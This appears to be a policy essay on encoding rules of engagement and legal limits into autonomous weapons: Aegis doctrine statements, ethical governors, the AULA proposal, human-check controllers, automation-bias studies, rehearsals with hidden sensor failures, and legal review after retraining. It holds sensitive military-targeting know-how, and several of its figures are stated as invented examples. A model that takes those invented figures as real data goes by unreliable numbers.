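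| That threaten friendly troops | The vehicle is within 3 kilometres of friendly troops and moving towards them | A stationary tank taking aim fails, and a tank driving over to surrender passes |

The word "threaten" loses the most meaning when the rules are put into software. A soldier would see at once that a tank with its gun trained on a trench is a threat and that one flying a white flag is not, but the software gets both cases wrong. The engineer could add a condition about where the gun is pointing, but the testers would then have to measure how well the camera can detect this. The surrendering tank would need a separate condition.

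The translation also has to specify what happens when a value is missing. An engineer might have written the fourth condition more simply as "no friendly vehicle within 500 metres". If the reports stop arriving, the software finds no friendly vehicle and permits the attack. Patriot's software had a similar flaw in 2003, when it counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. Requiring a recent report makes the software hold fire when none arrives.

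Five conditions that can each be true, false or unknown give 243 combinations, and the software should permit an attack in only one of them. A computer can check all 243 in moments, and it is worth repeating the check after every change, because a single mistyped symbol can turn "less than" into "more than". Nallur describes a robot that two researchers programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and warns that a small typing error could have reversed its priorities. Passing this check shows that the logic is right, but not that "moving towards friendly troops" was a good translation of "threaten", so the lawyer who approved the sentence should also read the conditions and try them on awkward cases such as the surrendering tank.

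### Rules that a crew enters before the fight

Aegis, the air-defence system aboard USS Gettysburg and many other warships, has long used rules of this kind. Its crews can enter "doctrine statements", if-then rules that set how the system responds to a tracked object that meets certain conditions. A hypothetical statement is "if an object is approaching from the north-west below 100 metres at more than twice the speed of sound, engage it automatically". The commander chooses which statements are active, and can have the system alert an operator instead of firing.

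*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack on an Aegis destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set the system to require an operator's permission, as usual in peacetime, and a key-operated switch has disabled the launchers. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away. The crew fires its own missiles too late to save the ship. Montgomery argues that policy-makers who insist on human judgment have outdated assumptions about how much time people will have to exercise it.

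The scene is fiction, and Montgomery concedes that an accidental launch in those waters could start a conflict with China. But it shows that a doctrine statement is most useful when its conditions fit the target and cannot fit anything worth protecting, so rule-writers should look for such conditions. No airliner or helicopter flies at twice the speed of sound just above the sea, so a statement limited to objects that do would put few bystanders at risk even if the IFF equipment had failed. A statement that covered any low-flying object without a friendly reply would be far more dangerous. It might have fitted the two F/A-18s that were coming in to land near USS Gettysburg while the ship's IFF was faulty. Patriot's missile profile was so broad that a descending Tornado matched it.

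### Software that can only refuse

Another approach leaves the weapon's planning software unchanged and adds a separate program that can block its proposals. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known early version. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a module that sits between the software that decides on an action and the parts of the machine that carry it out. Engineers store each limit from the laws of war or the ROE as a constraint, with a logical formula for the machine to evaluate. If a proposed action would break a constraint, the governor intervenes, notifies the planning software so it can look for another plan, and reports to the operator which constraint was at stake.

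Constraints state what must not happen, while ordinary rules usually state what to do. Nallur points out that if software enforces a constraint correctly, it is mathematically certain that the system will never enter the forbidden state, and that the system can report which constraint stopped it. The certainty applies only to the state as the software represents it, so software that forbids attacks on buses will let a munition dive at a bus that the classifier has labelled a tank.

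Arkin and colleagues built and demonstrated a prototype, which proves that such a module can run but provides little evidence of how it would perform in combat. Arkin also wanted military lawyers to receive a message for review afterwards, hoping to discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design. In an interview with Robohub, he said that his team had since developed a version for health care.

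A proposal from November 2026 adds signatures and records to the same basic idea. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. It would work as follows for a military system:

1. The armed forces enter each autonomous system in a register that names the responsible organisation and officer.
2. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual format and pairs paragraphs with code that states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom to notify.
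3. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature, which records who set the limits and makes later tampering detectable.
4. Before each act, a program called the legal interlock checks the plan and allows the act, denies it or refers it to a named commander.
5. The system keeps a record of each verdict and of the version of the plan that produced it.

On a drone, a dedicated chip would enforce the plan even without a radio link, and the drone's authority would end when it reached area or time limits set before launch. The plan could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer for some classes of attack. Getting these approvals requires a working link to both, so the requirement could not apply to the munition's ten-minute permission to attack alone after losing contact.

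Pairing each paragraph with its code is a good idea even for a staff that wants nothing else from AULA, because a lawyer and an engineer can then check the same page. The signature offers limited protection, since it proves who approved a text but not that the text is right. For example, one model message in the Sanremo handbook grants one rule in its opening paragraph and a different one in its list, and a valid signature would not correct that error.

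For weapons, AULA is still only a proposal. Its worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They are running simulations to compare the harm AI systems cause with and without AULA, but have no results yet. Under their proposal, the commander and the legal officer still make the judgments about distinction and proportionality.

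### A controller that sets the number of human checks

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, researchers at the US Army War College, worry in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that satellites and AI could find thousands of possible targets within a short time in a large war, leaving analysts with a long queue. They want to vary how often people check the machine. Their controller calls for minimum, moderate or maximum human involvement based on the AI's confidence in a target and the risk tolerance the commander sets with a dial. A person always makes the final decision to fire.

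The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's worked example, an AI confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate". Four rules therefore apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the designer has given those rules the outputs below, where 0 means minimum human involvement and 1 means maximum.

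| AI confidence | Commander's risk tolerance | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Low | 1 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 |
| High | Low | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0 |

The average is 0.5, which falls in the range for moderate involvement, 0.25 to 0.75. The AI therefore carries out the intermediate steps by itself, and a person inspects its work only if its confidence or its estimate of the risk to bystanders fails to meet a strict threshold. The blending keeps the level of checking from jumping whenever a score moves slightly across a cutoff.

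The weak point is the confidence score. Suppose the commander sets the dial to 50, which counts entirely as "moderate", and fog causes the classifier to label a bus as a tank with a confidence score of 95. Only the bottom row applies, so the controller calls for the fewest human checks when the score is most misleading. A staff that wants such a controller should add sensor condition as a third input, which the design allows, and ensure that this input can only increase the number of checks. The ROE should also limit how high a commander can set the dial. Otherwise, a commander could remove a check required by a superior without asking anyone.

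Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments for future work, so nobody knows whether the controller would save time or prevent mistakes. They also suggest that AI could later learn how many checks to require from how often people corrected its decisions. If operators approved almost everything, it would then learn that checks are unnecessary.

### Whether a machine can follow a rule at all

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following the laws of war demands far more than most people realise, because people are so good at it that they overlook the difficulty. Kevin Schieman, who taught at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, when he wrote the article, identifies three problems:

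- Legal rules vary in kind. Some are as specific as a computer command, while others are as general as a moral principle, and they may require, permit or forbid.
- They depend on words such as "reasonable" and "necessary", whose meaning comes from how a community uses them. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air, so the force of that rule depends on one adjective.
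- They have to be read together. A 1907 treaty forbids killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally taken to ban assassination, although nobody could work that out from the sentence alone.

Schieman also describes a conflict between rules that arose in recent wars. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, but ROE have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. Deciding whether that permission goes too far requires knowing why both rules exist.

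He takes seriously the reply that a machine only has to behave lawfully, whether or not it understands the law. He answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn something close to the rule against targeting civilians, but perhaps with exceptions that nobody could see. It might also fail in situations unlike its examples.

A more modest reply is that encoded rules need only restrict the machine, while people judge the rest. With both the governor and AULA, a person decides what is reasonable for one mission and writes down an area, a time and a list of targets. These limits are explicit, so Schieman's worry about a rule hidden inside a trained model does not apply. This is a good answer for attacks on ground targets but a weaker one for missile defence, where holding fire can lead to deaths. Someone must still decide beforehand whether self-defence overrides a limit,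 which is Schieman's third problem again, although that person now has time to think about it.

His objection still largely applies to target identification, which is usually missing from the reply. The limit "only these four types of armoured vehicle" is explicit, but a trained model classifies objects as one of those types, and nobody can fully inspect what the model has learned.

### A limit depends on the sensor behind it

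If an enemy shifts a munition's calculated position by 1,200 metres, the munition will apply the farmland boundary in the wrong place, even if the boundary is encoded perfectly. AULA would reject data whose origin or integrity it could not verify. This check catches a forged message, but a genuine receiver that picks up a false satellite signal will produce a false position that is properly signed.

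The remedy is to make the rule check that the sensor is working properly. For example, the area condition could require the position from satellite navigation to agree within 100 metres with the position found by matching the ground to stored images. If they disagree, the software would treat the position as unknown and withhold the attack. The display should also report the result as "no encoded limit broken", because a green light marked "authorised" could lead the operator to think that someone has approved the attack.

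### How far people rely on automated advice

Most designs that leave judgment to people assume that people will exercise it. They may instead rely on the machine more than its accuracy warrants, which researchers call automation bias. They may act on its wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did an online exercise in which they had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet faced ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, the cadet received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. A note described the adviser as extensively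 tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right varied at random. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, where the AI was wrong (statistical estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
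| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the machine, but it is unclear whether their training was the reason. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing with two possible answers. The difference in how often the groups followed the machine into errors remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. But the surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

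The 44% figure is poor evidence that officers reject good advice nearly half the time. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of people's reluctance to accept correct advice, but it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's answer and there was nothing to change. Their analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about the number in which cadets would have received any AI advice at the easier level.

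Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the note said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it said that testing was continuing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the note did not show whether the advice was right. The response at least suggests that officers pay attention to what they read about testing, which makes a misleading performance statement more dangerous.

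Civilian studies suggest that automation bias depends heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the clearest cases involved paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did something close to their own job. This is encouraging, but an expert at a desk has more time than an air-defence crew.

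Reliable automation can make operators less careful about checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the software identify 500 vehicles correctly has little reason to check the next one closely. Hawley's account of Patriot adds that operators lose skill when the machine does the work.

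Warnings and explanations on the screen may help. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German sensor maker and a research institute, proposes a display for submarine crews that prompts the operator for help when the software's confidence is low. In its example, the software cannot determine whether a fishing boat is military. A coloured overlay shows that the boat's harpoon is influencing the classification, so the operator can discount it. The display would not prompt the operator if the software were wrong but its confidence were high. Kahn and colleagues note research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

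The cadets' experiment did not measure how often people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm. Those failures matter most when a sensor malfunctions without warning, and a unit can measure them only by rehearsing.

### A rehearsal in which inputs fail without warning

Each crew of the loitering munition could run six simulated two-hour searches, spread over several weeks, using the same software and encoded limits as in combat. Four of the searches would each contain one hidden failure, at a time the crew cannot predict, and the other two would contain none. The controllers would tell the crew only that any search may be normal.

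| Hidden failure | What the crew could notice | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite position drifts by 2 metres a second | Roads in the video no longer match the map | Declare "contested" and stop all attacks |
| One camera's picture freezes, though each message carries the right time | Smoke and trees stop moving | Declare "contested" until the cause is clear |
| The software stops flagging one type of tank | Scouts report tanks that never appear as alerts | Declare "degraded", watch the raw video and warn other crews |
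| Reports of friendly positions arrive a minute late, so the software refuses a real target | The display names the condition that failed | Declare "degraded" and ask troops nearby to confirm the target |

The refusal is included because a crew under pressure may try to bypass a limit it does not understand. The software therefore needs a setting for degraded conditions that accepts the troops' report in place of the late feed, and the crew has to know how to select it. The officer's order to bring Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 shows what can happen when people give orders without knowing the machine's settings. The brigade commander should also take part, since a stand-in who always answers the radio immediately will make the unit look faster than it is.

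The controllers record four things:

- **Time to notice** runs from the start of the failure until someone says that something is wrong or acts on it.
- **Time to change authority** runs from that moment until every operator is working under the new condition.
- **Wrong engagements** are attacks on anything that is not a lawful target, or that the rules did not permit at the time.
- **Missed threats** are real targets that the crew could have attacked within the rules but let go.

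They should also record these in the searches without a failure, because a crew that stops whenever the picture flickers can look excellent. The results below are invented and cover three crews. The times and wrong engagements come from the search with the drifting position, and the missed threats come from all six searches, which contained 120 armoured vehicles.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
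| Time to notice | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to change authority | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Wrong engagements | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Missed threats | 4 | 5 | 41 |

Crews A and B took ten minutes in all and made the same number of mistakes, but they need different training. Crew A saw the problem almost at once, but then waited for proof or did not know who was allowed to declare a new condition. Its members should practise declaring one on suspicion. Crew B believed the display and needs practice in comparing the video with the map. Crew C made no mistakes but stopped so often, even when nothing was wrong, that a third of the armour got past.

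The rehearsal should also measure how well operators catch mislabelled vehicles. In the farmland with 20 armoured vehicles and five buses, only about one alert in 40 is a bus. Testing an operator on 30 buses at that rate would take 1,200 alerts, or nearly seven hours of checks at 20 seconds each. Making every fourth alert a bus would be faster, but operators look harder when they expect errors, so the test would overstate how many they normally catch. A sensible compromise is to train crews with frequent errors but measure their performance with rare ones, pooling the results of several crews.

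A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that a crew will reliably catch a hidden failure. If a crew catches it in ten out of ten independent rehearsals, the result supports only the claim that the crew would miss fewer than about 26% of such failures. Rehearsals are more useful for finding bad rules than for confirming that a rule works. If every crew needs several minutes to notice the drifting position, more practice may not be enough, and the staff should keep the munition further from the town or require a second source of position data before any attack.

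## Changing the rules when sensors, software or enemy tactics change

At a West Point symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. Friendly sensors stop recognising the tanks as military objectives, and the friendly force wants a software update within hours. McKee and Colclough (2025), in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, use the scenario to ask when such an update needs a new legal review. They think the scenario is becoming realistic because each side in Ukraine responds quickly to the other's innovations, and both are moving towards autonomous weapons.

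Suppose an enemy tries this against the loitering munition, which runs software version 3.2, and the share of armoured vehicles it recognises falls from 99% to 30% (an invented figure). In the farmland with 20 armoured vehicles and five buses, the munitions now attack an average of six armoured vehicles and, as before, half a bus. About 8% of attacks hit buses, up from 2%, even though the software is no more likely than before to mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle. The mission therefore no longer meets the condition that at least 95% of flagged objects be armoured vehicles. The crew sees fewer alerts and may conclude that the enemy has withdrawn.

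The commander therefore needs to narrow the munition's permissions before anyone has written an update.

### From the first missed tank to the next launch

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Scouts, or operators watching the raw video, see tanks that the munition ignored | Everyone takes the lack of alerts for a lack of tanks |
| Retraining | Engineers collect images of tanks with tyres and train version 3.3 | The first images show few tanks, from few angles |
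| Testing | Testers try the new version on tanks and on civilian objects | They have time only for tanks |
| Legal review | A lawyer decides whether the change needs a new review and, if so, carries it out | The file waits at a distant headquarters |
| ROE | The staff rewrites limits that relied on the old error rates | The old limits stay in force with the new software |
| Crew briefing | Every shift learns what has changed and what nobody has tested | The night crew launches version 3.3 on a briefing about 3.2 |

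Retraining may well be the quickest stage, because armed forces have worked on it for years. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that an updated Army regulation called for "shortened timelines" in reprogramming software as enemies adapt. It also gave soldiers a "reach-back" capability to call on specialists elsewhere.

Testing is harder to speed up. If positioning a vehicle and flying a munition past it takes ten minutes per trial, 29 trials take nearly five hours and 299 take just over two days. Retraining can also unintentionally change how the software labels other objects. For example, if it learns that tyres indicate a tank, it may mistake a silage heap for one, because farmers often use old tyres to hold down the plastic sheets over their silage. Testers can run thousands of stored images through the new version overnight to see whether it mislabels objects that the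 old version got right, but few of those images will show a silage heap or a bus with tyres on its roof.

The enemy may exploit the update too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes attackers who change a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military vehicle. After this update, a few tyres might be enough to cause that mistake.

The wording of the rules may also need to change. Tyres can hide a turret as well as a camouflage net can, so an operator who must see tracks and a turret before attacking would have to reject the tanks that the update was meant to find. Letting the operator accept another visible feature instead would loosen the rule, and may require a request to higher headquarters.

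The crew briefing should compare pictures of tyre-covered tanks with pictures of silage heaps and lorries loaded with tyres, and list what the testers have not tried. Before each shift, operators could sort 20 such pictures, which would test their understanding of the briefing better than having them sign a form.

### The duty to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon on conditions, which the staff can write into the ROE. Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, imagines a vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at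 high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist for using the vehicle only in the conditions where it works.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan. The United States has not joined the Protocol and does not regard Article 36 as customary law, but its own policy requires reviews. McKee and Colclough note that it was reviewing weapons before the Protocol existed.

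Department of Defense Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. U.S. Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), assigns the Army's reviews to the National Security Law Division, which acts for the Army's chief lawyer, who may appoint other offices to review particular systems. The regulation also covers weapons that are bought off the shelf or fielded rapidly.

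American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, they consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement. Retraining the munition on tanks with tyres hardly affects the answers about suffering and prohibited categories. A reviewer would call the munition inherently indiscriminate only if retraining made it much worse at telling buses from tanks. A second review would therefore be useful mainly for reconsidering the restrictions.

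### When retraining needs a new review

Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it needs another review. Buchan argues that Article 36 requires one only after a "material" change. Under this test, software that defends a state's own network would need a new review if engineers modified it to attack the enemy's network, but a drone would not need one if engineers only made it lighter to save fuel. Retraining falls between these examples because the munition still attacks the same four types of vehicle but may hit different objects by mistake.

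Besides the lawyers' review, the 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires senior officials to approve some modified weapons again. The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior officials' reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, so the wording below may have changed.

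The last column of the table is an inference from each test. The British test comes from a 2016 Ministry of Defence document that Buchan quotes, and the account of Regulation 27-53 comes from McKee and Colclough.

| Source | What triggers a new review or approval | Does retraining on tanks with tyres trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, as Buchan reads it | A material change | Yes, if the munition becomes likely to hit different things |
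| Directive 2311.01 | Any modification of a weapon | Probably, if retraining counts as modifying the weapon |
| Regulation 27-53 | Soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects | The use stays the same, but the effects depend on the new error rates |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Algorithms, missions, places, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval | Depends on how broadly that approval described camouflage |
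| United Kingdom | Any change in use or capability | Probably |

Several of these answers depend on the new version's error rates, so a lawyer cannot say whether the change is material until testers have measured them. Anyone who skips the review because "it is only retraining" is assuming, without test results, that the change is immaterial.

Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, instead extends the legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. An Australian lawyer would consider the tyre update as part of continuing work on a munition they already knew, without first having to decide whether the update had made it a new weapon. Buchan thinks the law does not require continuous review, and it could overwhelm reviewers with trivial changes. It still seems the safer choice for a model that engineers retrain every few weeks. However, the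 guide describes what Australia will do, so it doesn't show how fast Australian lawyers can clear an update.

These tests would be hard to apply to a munition that kept learning during missions, because there would be no fixed version to review. The simplest rule is to forbid learning in flight and allow only updates engineers install between missions.

### Moving the review closer to the front

McKee and Colclough call the Army's centralised process a "single point of failure" that cannot match the speed of innovation on the battlefield. They give no figures for how long reviews take now. They make three proposals:

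- **First reviews by unit lawyers.** A brigade's lawyer would draft a preliminary review, perhaps during an experiment in peacetime, and more senior lawyers would give final approval as the weapon matured. During named combat operations, lower levels could approve more by themselves.
- **Delegation to theatre level.** Commanders and lawyers responsible for a whole region would handle certain kinds of review. Headquarters might review the basic system once and leave modifications to the theatre. The Army would also define "substantial modification" more strictly, including when retraining counts as one.
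- **A fast-track board.** A board at the National Security Law Division would set priorities and move urgent cases forward, with AI-enabled criteria to screen and rank requests.

Unit lawyers have the least independence because they work beside the commander who wants the update immediately, and refusing takes some courage when enemy tanks are approaching. Review by more senior lawyers helps, but the munition could hit several buses before they finish. A unit lawyer's approval should therefore expire within days.

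Expertise is a more serious problem. Buchan accepts that battlefield commanders can carry out reviews with their legal advisers, but for AI he doubts that they will have the technical knowledge or be able to reach engineers who do. A full review also covers human rights and environmental law, which few brigade lawyers know well. The best solution is for specialists to review the munition first and set limits on its error rates and target types, so that the unit lawyer only has to check that the update stays within them. Delegation has some support in cyber operations, where most of the experts who wrote a leading manual thought a legal adviser's advice could replace a formal review.

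Delegation could also produce inconsistent standards. Two brigades might receive the same update and reach opposite conclusions, and because states usually keep reviews secret, they might never find out. A shared library of reviews and test results would help, but a theatre office would help more because it would see every unit's request.

Delegating authority to theatre level therefore looks like the best option for retraining, provided headquarters has set measurable limits first. According to the Lieber Institute, McKee is the Judge Advocate for United States Army Europe-Africa, the kind of headquarters that would gain authority from this change. His position gives him an interest in the proposal and, presumably, first-hand knowledge of the delays. The fast-track board would preserve expertise and consistency, but every unit would still depend on one office. A dangerous update might also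 get little attention if the board's screening software ranked it as routine.

The Pentagon is already trying a faster review process for counter-drone weapons. Under a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should review these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Officials can also give interim or time-limited approval when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable.

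The memorandum addresses inconsistent standards by having the Pentagon's counter-drone task force store technical data and hazard assessments for everyone to use (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The services will also share completed legal reviews (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*).

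Reviewers will find it easier to approve than to refuse, because they must sign a written explanation only when they refuse. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". ExecutiveGov says that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That is reasonable, but a staff that copies this model for other weapons should also require a signed note with each approval, listing what nobody has tested. Even ten days is a long time when the enemy can change a disguise overnight.

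### A change procedure for the munition

The staff can prepare most of the response before an enemy changes tactics. The ROE annex that permits autonomous attacks should name the software version, camera and performance statement on which its limits are based. If a munition reports any other version, the crew treats it as degraded under the authority table for abnormal conditions. The 2023 directive already requires autonomous weapons to give operators "transparent feedback on system status" (annotated edition, CNAS 2023), and that feedback should include the version number.

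MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A similar record of the munition's training images would be a useful addition to the annex, because an investigator could later check whether any of them showed tyres on something other than a tank.

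As with a declared sensor failure, anyone in the launch unit, at brigade or at division may suspend an authority, but only the brigade commander may restore it. If the update adds a target type or raises error rates above those the lawyers relied on, the commander also needs a new legal review.

| Event that suspends an authority | Who is likely to notice | What the brigade commander needs before restoring it |
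|---|---|---|
| A munition reports a version or camera that the annex does not name | The console, automatically | Test results for that version and camera |
| The munition ignores two or more listed vehicles in one mission | Scouts or operators | A likely cause, and trials on vehicles with the same disguise |
| Someone reports a strike on a civilian object | Troops, residents or aid workers | The cause, and trials on objects of that kind |
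| The enemy captures an intact munition | Intelligence staff | The results of a new attempt by testers to deceive it |
| The annex expires | The console, automatically | An up-to-date performance statement |

Suspension should be quicker than restoration, partly because a premature restoration can kill a busload of people, while a needless suspension usually lets some tanks escape for a few hours.

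A mistaken attack is also much stronger evidence about a new version than a correct one. Suppose the version hits a civilian vehicle in either 1% or 20% of its attacks, and nobody knows which. A mistaken attack is 20 times as likely if the rate is 20%, but a correct attack is only about 1.24 times as likely if the rate is 1% (99% divided by 80%). It therefore takes about 14 correct attacks to cancel out the evidence of a single mistake. This makes one report of a mistake a good reason to suspend use of the new version, but an afternoon without further reports a poor reason to resume it.

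A suspension should normally move decisions to the operator and leave some way to attack. Otherwise an enemy could stop every munition in the brigade by driving two disguised tanks past its scouts. During an armoured attack, the commander must also weigh the risk to friendly troops.

If a permission has an expiry date, whoever wants it to continue has to justify renewing it. The annex for a barely tested update might last 72 hours, while the annex for an update with a full performance statement might last a month. A busy staff could renew annexes out of habit, so each renewal should list the trials completed since the last one.

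Engineers should also keep version 3.2 ready to reload in case 3.3 starts attacking silage heaps. Reloading it brings back the error rate that testers measured on buses, but also the failure to recognise tanks with tyres. At 30% recognition, version 3.2 no longer meets the 95% condition in the farmland, so the staff cannot just restore its old permissions. Each version needs an annex that reflects how the enemy's tanks look now. The unit should avoid flying both versions at once, because an operator watching ten munitions may forget which version each one is running.

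### What 29 clean trials permit

Suppose the testers have five hours before the next mission, complete 29 trials of version 3.3 and see no errors. They can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, but only for the kind of object and the conditions they tried. What they can claim therefore depends heavily on how they divide the trials. The table assumes that all 20 armoured vehicles in the farmland now carry tyres. Its last column gives the worst result consistent with the testers' claims.

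| 29 trials, no errors | What the testers may claim | Highest share of attacks that could hit buses |
|---|---|---|
| 29 tanks with tyres | Version 3.3 misses fewer than 10% of them | About 22%, because it might attack all five buses |
| 29 buses | It mistakes fewer than 10% of them for armour | 100%, because it might recognise no tanks |
| 15 tanks with tyres and 14 buses | It misses fewer than about 18% of the tanks and mistakes fewer than about 19% of the buses | About 6% |

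A commander worried about tanks will probably want all 29 trials on tanks, which would leave the risk to buses unmeasured. Splitting the trials gives a more useful result, although 6% is still just outside the limit. The combined result is also a little less certain, because each of its two claims has a 5% chance of being wrong.

The testers may well see an error, because version 3.2 mistook 10% of buses for armour. If 3.3 is no better, it has a 77% chance of making that mistake at least once in 14 buses. If it does, the testers should report the error with the other results, rather than run another 14 and report only those. Even a clean result would not cover silage heaps, lorries carrying tyres, rain or darkness.

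Until the testers know more, the brigade commander can apply the existing rules for degraded conditions to version 3.3:

| Authority | Normal rule | Rule for version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles, ordinary search | Operator verifies and fires | Operator fires after a second current source confirms the target |
| Armoured vehicles, during an armoured attack | Munition verifies and fires, and the operator can stop it | Operator verifies and fires |
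| The same, after the link fails | Munition attacks inside an approved strip for ten minutes | Munition stops |
| The named ammunition truck | Operator verifies with a second source and fires on the battery commander's order | No change, if the update altered only the classifier |

The truck is an exception to the degraded rules because the operator identifies it from the video, without the classifier. The engineers have to confirm that the update did not change the video or the steering.

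These limits weaken the defence less than they seem to. The two operators can still check up to 12 vehicles in the first two minutes of an armoured attack, and version 3.2 would find only six of the 20 tanks even if it had full permission to fire by itself.

More trials can soon justify wider permissions. Bringing the total to 29 tanks and 29 buses takes less than ten hours altogether. If the testers still see no errors, the highest share of attacks that could hit buses drops below 3%. The commander could then consider restoring automatic fire during an armoured attack, in farmland where scouts have found no silage heaps, tractors or lorries. If any of those objects were present, the system would need trials on them first.

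### Why reports from the field are weak evidence

If the update is released now, its results in combat may not show whether it works. A munition's camera stops sending pictures when it hits, and what remains may be a burnt wreck behind enemy lines. Suppose the staff can establish what the munition hit in only 20 of 50 attacks, and two of those 20 were mistakes. The error rate among the checked attacks is 10%, but if an officer assumes the other 30 hit tanks, the reported rate drops to 4%. The 20 may not be typical either, because wrecks near friendly troops are easier to inspect than wrecks near a distant village.

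Even if the staff learned which of the 50 attacks were mistakes, it could not reliably tell whether an update had doubled the share of mistaken attacks from 2% to 4%. It would expect one mistake from the old version and two from the new one. But the old version has a 26% chance of making at least two, and the new one has a 40% chance of making no more than one. Telling them apart reliably would take several hundred attacks, and by then the enemy will probably have switched from tyres to something else.

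Missed tanks are even harder to count, because the munition keeps no record of a vehicle it failed to recognise. Someone has to see the tank and notice that the munition gave no alert for it.

Reports of civilian harm, if they arrive at all, can take weeks, and by then the unit may have installed two more software updates. Each munition should therefore transmit its software version, position and last image before impact, so that staff can match a late report to the version used and check whether the current version has the same fault.

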